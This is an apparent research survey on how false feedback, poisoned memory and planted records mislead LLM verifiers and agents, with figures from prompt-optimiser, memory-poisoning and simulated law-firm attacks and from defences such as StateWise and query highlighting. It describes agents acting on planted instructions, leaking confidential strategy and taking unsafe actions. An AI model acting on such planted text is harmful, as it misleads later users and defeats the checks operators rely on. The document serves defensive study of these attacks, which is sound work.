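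Asking the model again did not help. Mistral's most common answer over five attempts was right for half of the questions when the passages were true and for none when they were false, but the five answers agreed with each other about as often in both cases.

The same weakness appeared in the team's own system without an attacker. When a user asked about NVIDIA's revenue, the system answered with sample figures for AMD, another chipmaker. The validator passed the answer because every number matched the system's notes.

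Adding more verifiers doesn't solve the problem if they all read the same store. Let s be the chance that the store is false on the point in question, and e the chance that a verifier approves a wrong answer when the store is right. If a false store misleads every verifier, and their other mistakes are independent, the chance that all k verifiers approve a wrong answer is

P(all approve) = s + (1 − s) · eᵏ

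With s = 0.05 and e = 0.2, one verifier approves 24% of wrong answers, three verifiers together approve 5.8%, and ten approve 5.0%. Adding more verifiers cannot bring the rate below s. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) derives a similar limit for critics with the same blind spots and concludes that only something new, such as another source, a tool or a human expert, can lower it. Verifiers can share blind spots even when the store is sound. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) points out that a verifier may do well on random errors and still miss the errors its own generator tends to make.

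A second source helps only if the verifier uses it. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked models whether answers cited internet standards that newer documents had replaced. The models could see the title, date and summary of both documents. Some also received a line from a register of replacements. The researchers had removed half of the register's entries, so it listed the outdated standards in those entries as still in force. The table covers the 24 outdated citations whose entries were missing.

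| Verifier | Caught from the documents alone | Caught with the incomplete register | Caught when the register was labelled unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 2 |

The evidence that exposed the error was still in the context, but the models mostly followed the register. When its entry was changed to the true statement that no replacement was on record, the models still missed errors they had previously caught. An attacker could therefore mislead such a verifier by deleting a record, without writing anything false. Labelling the register as unverified helped three of the four models but brought back false alarms. For example, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 10 of 48 standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced, compared with none when it followed the register.

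An operator could instead run the two checks separately. Of the 48 outdated citations in the test, a plain lookup in the damaged register finds the 24 whose entries survived, and GPT-5.5 found 23 of the other 24 when it read only the documents. Flagging a citation if either check finds it outdated would therefore catch 47 of the 48, but it would also wrongly flag 8 of the 48 updated standards.

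## False feedback and records that persist across tasks

A misled verifier can do more lasting harm when the system saves its corrections. The system may rewrite the model's standing instructions, store a written lesson, or change a record that later tasks read. One false verdict can then affect the answers other people get.

*Reflexion* (2023) describes an early system that saves lessons. One model attempts a task, a second scores the attempt, and a third uses the score and the record of the attempt to write advice. The system stores this advice and gives it to the first model on later attempts. If the second model wrongly marks an attempt as a failure, the third explains a mistake that never happened, and the explanation stays in memory.

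Such a memory can accumulate false records even without an attacker. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) examined ReasoningBank, which saves short lessons from each task a web agent attempts and labels them as successes or failures based on a model's verdict. On shopping tasks, 52.9% of the "success" entries came from failed attempts when the agent ran on Gemini, and 59.5% when it ran on GPT. The agent referred to at least one saved lesson in over 95% of its tasks with Gemini and over 75% with GPT.

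### Prompts rewritten from scores

*Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that improve a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each user's query. In each round, the model answers a batch of queries and a scoring model rates the answers. A language model called the optimiser then reads the results and rewrites the prompt. The study used GPT-4.1 as both the answering model and the optimiser, for 50 rounds of ten queries.

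The training queries in the main tests were all harmful requests from HarmBench, a benchmark for testing whether models refuse such requests. The researchers measured attack success as the share of 300 other HarmBench requests that the model complied with. They reported the highest share in any round minus the share at the start.

| What the attacker controlled | Score the operator chose | Attack success at the start | Highest afterwards | Rise |
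|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Helpfulness | 0.07 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| Queries | Correctness | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Queries and the score itself | Helpfulness | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| The same, with GPT-5.1 | Helpfulness | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Queries containing false reward text | Helpfulness | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| The same, with 10% harmful queries | Helpfulness | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Queries containing false reward text | Correctness | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

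(Some rises differ slightly from the subtraction because of rounding.)

Harmful queries alone did no damage when the operator scored helpfulness, because the optimiser responded by instructing the model to refuse them. The damage was greatest when the attacker replaced the helpfulness score with one that rewarded harmful answers. The optimiser still had instructions to maximise helpfulness, and because it received only a number, it could not detect that the score now measured something else. In a corrective loop, the score corresponds to the verifier's verdict, so an attacker who controls the verdict may not need to plant a fact.

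Attack success also depended heavily on which score the operator chose. An honest correctness score raised it by 0.18 without any false feedback. When the attacker also put false reward text in the queries, the combination did as much damage as full control of the helpfulness score, but required much less access.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a defence called highlighting, which marks where each user's query begins and ends so that the optimiser can treat the false reward text as part of the query. Highlighting cut the rise from 0.23 to 0.07 without lowering the helpfulness score. It would not help if the attacker controlled the real score. For that case, they suggest comparing several independent scores, but they did not test this.

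Each figure comes from a single run, and taking the highest of 50 measurements favours large rises. The tests are good evidence that false feedback can corrupt instructions that every later user receives, but they measured compliance with harmful requests, not how many factual answers would become wrong.

### Poisoned memory

Memory systems let an agent carry notes from one session to the next. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that last across sessions. Several such benchmarks have appeared since.

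*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel et al., 2026) tested five memory systems with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent. The attacker's only action was to add text to the result of one tool call, such as an email that the agent read. The agent then worked through sequences of 3 to 35 tasks of the same kind. The planted instruction affected at least one later task in 15–46% of sequences, depending on the memory system. When the researchers tuned the text to each system, the range rose to 30–71%.

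As with a planted document, success depends on how often the system retrieves the entry and how often the agent then acts on it. With the tuned text and a memory system called A-MEM, the two rates were 93.4% and 47.1%, so the attack affected 44.0% of later tasks. In longer sequences that mixed four kinds of task and began with about 50 ordinary conversations already in memory, the rates fell to 38.0% and 12.3%, and the attack affected 4.7% of later tasks. Mixing the tasks mainly made the agent less likely to act on the planted text, while the fuller memory made the system less likely to retrieve it. On the other systems, the attack affected between 0% and 5.3% of later tasks. An attack on a well-used memory is therefore much less likely to affect any one task, but it can continue for as long as the entry remains.

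The planted text also spread into new entries in all five systems. When an agent acts on a planted instruction, the memory system may record the action as a new note, so deleting the original entry can leave copies behind. Ordinary task success stayed largely unchanged in the sequences with a full memory, so an operator who watched only completion rates would probably have missed the attack. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) reports a similar problem without an attacker. The agent still completed the task in 5 of the 16 episodes where it used a saved memory harmfully.

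Saved records can mislead a model even when all of them are genuine. Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *MemForm*, tested six models on decisions that each model had made properly both without any memory and with a clean one, so the results are close to harmful flip rates. Replacing part of a genuine history with forged records changed 19.1% of Claude Sonnet 5's decisions and 78.5% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's in multiple-choice tests. Keeping only a misleading selection of genuine records changed 52.4% and 84.3%, though each of those records could have passed a check for truth. The researchers made the selection themselves and did not measure how easily an outsider could influence it.

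### Planted notes in a law firm's files

Agents also read records that people and other software maintain. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulated a law firm in which an agent reads client files, researches cases, drafts documents and writes to clients. In 200 of the tasks, the user's request was innocent, but an attacker had planted material in places such as case notes, stored documents and research annotations, or had altered the descriptions of the agent's tools. The attacker's aims included inserting damaging admissions into a document and sending confidential strategy to an outsider.

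Across eight set-ups, the attacks' success rate on the legal tasks ranged from 26.6% against Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 to 76.6% against OpenClaw with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In the successful attacks through the firm's records, agents acted on planted material much as they would on a genuine internal note. Across the platform's domains, agents almost always refused when the researchers stated the malicious goals openly. The legal rates combine all routes of attack, with no separate figure for notes. The researchers had developed the attacks against an agent running GPT-5.1, so the attacks were not a random sample of bad notes.

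This evidence and the *MemoryDojo* results concern planted instructions more than false facts, but the platform's finance tests come closer to the latter. On average across nine set-ups, attacks that inflated the size of a trade the user had requested succeeded 40.7% of the time, compared with 3.2% for attacks that tried to sell everything and transfer the money out. Changing one number in a task the agent was already doing was much more effective than introducing an unrelated action. A false threshold or account number in a saved correction would change a task just as inconspicuously.

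### Repairing a false record

Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the harm from a single wrong record in *StateWise*, again without an attacker. In their example, a coding agent has an outdated record that lists a shared branch of a project as unprotected, and the agent tries to overwrite the branch. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 150 coding tasks and changed only one record between conditions.

| Condition of the record | Tasks handled correctly and safely (%) | Tasks with an unsafe action (%) |
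|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7 | 0.0 |
| Wrong | 38.7 | 42.7 |
| Deleted | 45.3 | 9.3 |
| Wrong, then repaired by StateWise | 93.3 | 0.0 |

Deleting the wrong record prevented most of the unsafe actions but restored little of the lost performance, because the agent still needed the information. StateWise identifies which records affect the agent's plan by changing or removing them one at a time. It then checks those records against the current project or asks the developer, saves the verified value, and has the agent plan again. The agent performed better after this repair than when the record was correct from the start, probably because the checks also helped on tasks where this record had not been the problem.

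StateWise's repairs carried over to later tasks. In 32 sequences of four tasks, agents completed 92.7% of the later tasks correctly after StateWise had a chance to repair the wrong record during the first task, compared with 1.0% when the record stayed wrong. With a defence that screened records by their origin, the figure was also 1.0%, presumably because a record from a trusted source can still be out of date. The tests used simulated developers and one wrong record at a time. An attacker who could also falsify the evidence StateWise uses to check records might defeat it.

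Agents are less reliable when they have to clean up their own memory. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran 310 attacks on each of 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. On average, the planted content persisted in 84.2% of cases and led to the intended harm in 50.3%. When then asked in general terms to repair its memory, the agent removed or neutralised the planted content in 86.3% of the poisoned cases, but it did so without also losing good memories in only 56.1%. The lowest and highest repair rates, 21.2% and 93.3%, both came from combinations that used A-MEM, so the choice of memory system alone does not guarantee a good repair.

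These results suggest the following differences between a one-off correction and a saved one:

| | One-off correction | Saved correction |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | One answer and whatever people do with it | Every later task that retrieves the record or a copy |
| Detection | The false fact and the spoiled answer occur in the same task | The harm may appear much later, in a task that otherwise succeeds |
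| Repair | Correct the answer | Replace the record, find its copies and recheck the work that used them |

### Expiry, review and rollback

An expiry date would limit how long a saved correction can do harm. Chen, Xie and colleagues illustrate the need with a supplier's payment instruction that is valid only until 30 June. The memory system saves the payment details without the date, and in July the agent pays an obsolete account. An expiry date would prevent this only if the memory system kept it when summarising, and it would not stop a false record from doing harm before it expired. None of these experiments tested expiry dates as a defence. The *StateWise* results suggest that an expired record should trigger a new check, because deleting it may leave the agent without information it needs.

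Some experimental evidence supports a related precaution, which is to include a checking step in the records agents reuse. *Experience Rot* (2026) gave six models a record of an earlier task whose procedure had since gone out of date. Agents succeeded on 88% of new tasks when the record included a step that read back the stored result to confirm it, and on 58% when it did not. They copied the step, reading back their own first change in 84% of runs, compared with 17% when the record lacked it. The researchers had written these records by hand. When agents were given records of their own earlier work, they read back only 30% of the time and succeeded on 46% of tasks, so an operator would have to add the checking step deliberately.

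Review before saving is meant to keep false corrections out altogether. The closest test is in *MemForm*, where Pan and colleagues tried five automatic defences on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 58.8% of the time on average across five kinds of manipulation. Having a language model judge the material lowered this rate by 1.3 percentage points, and the best defence lowered it by 8.2. The study did not test human reviewers, who might do better. However, a reviewer who saw only the records chosen for saving could still approve a misleading selection. DeepSeek kept to the right decision in 28.8% of cases when given such a selection and in 96.2% when given the full set of records, so a reviewer should also see what the system plans to leave out.

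Rollback, which restores a copy of the memory from before the false record entered, has also been proposed but not tested in these experiments. Unlike deleting one entry, it would remove the copies of that record that had spread since then. But it would also discard every good memory saved in the meantime, and the operator would need to know when the false record arrived. StateWise keeps the old value of each record it repairs and the evidence for the change, which could allow a more selective reversal. Neither approach can recall a letter or reverse a payment that an agent has already sent.
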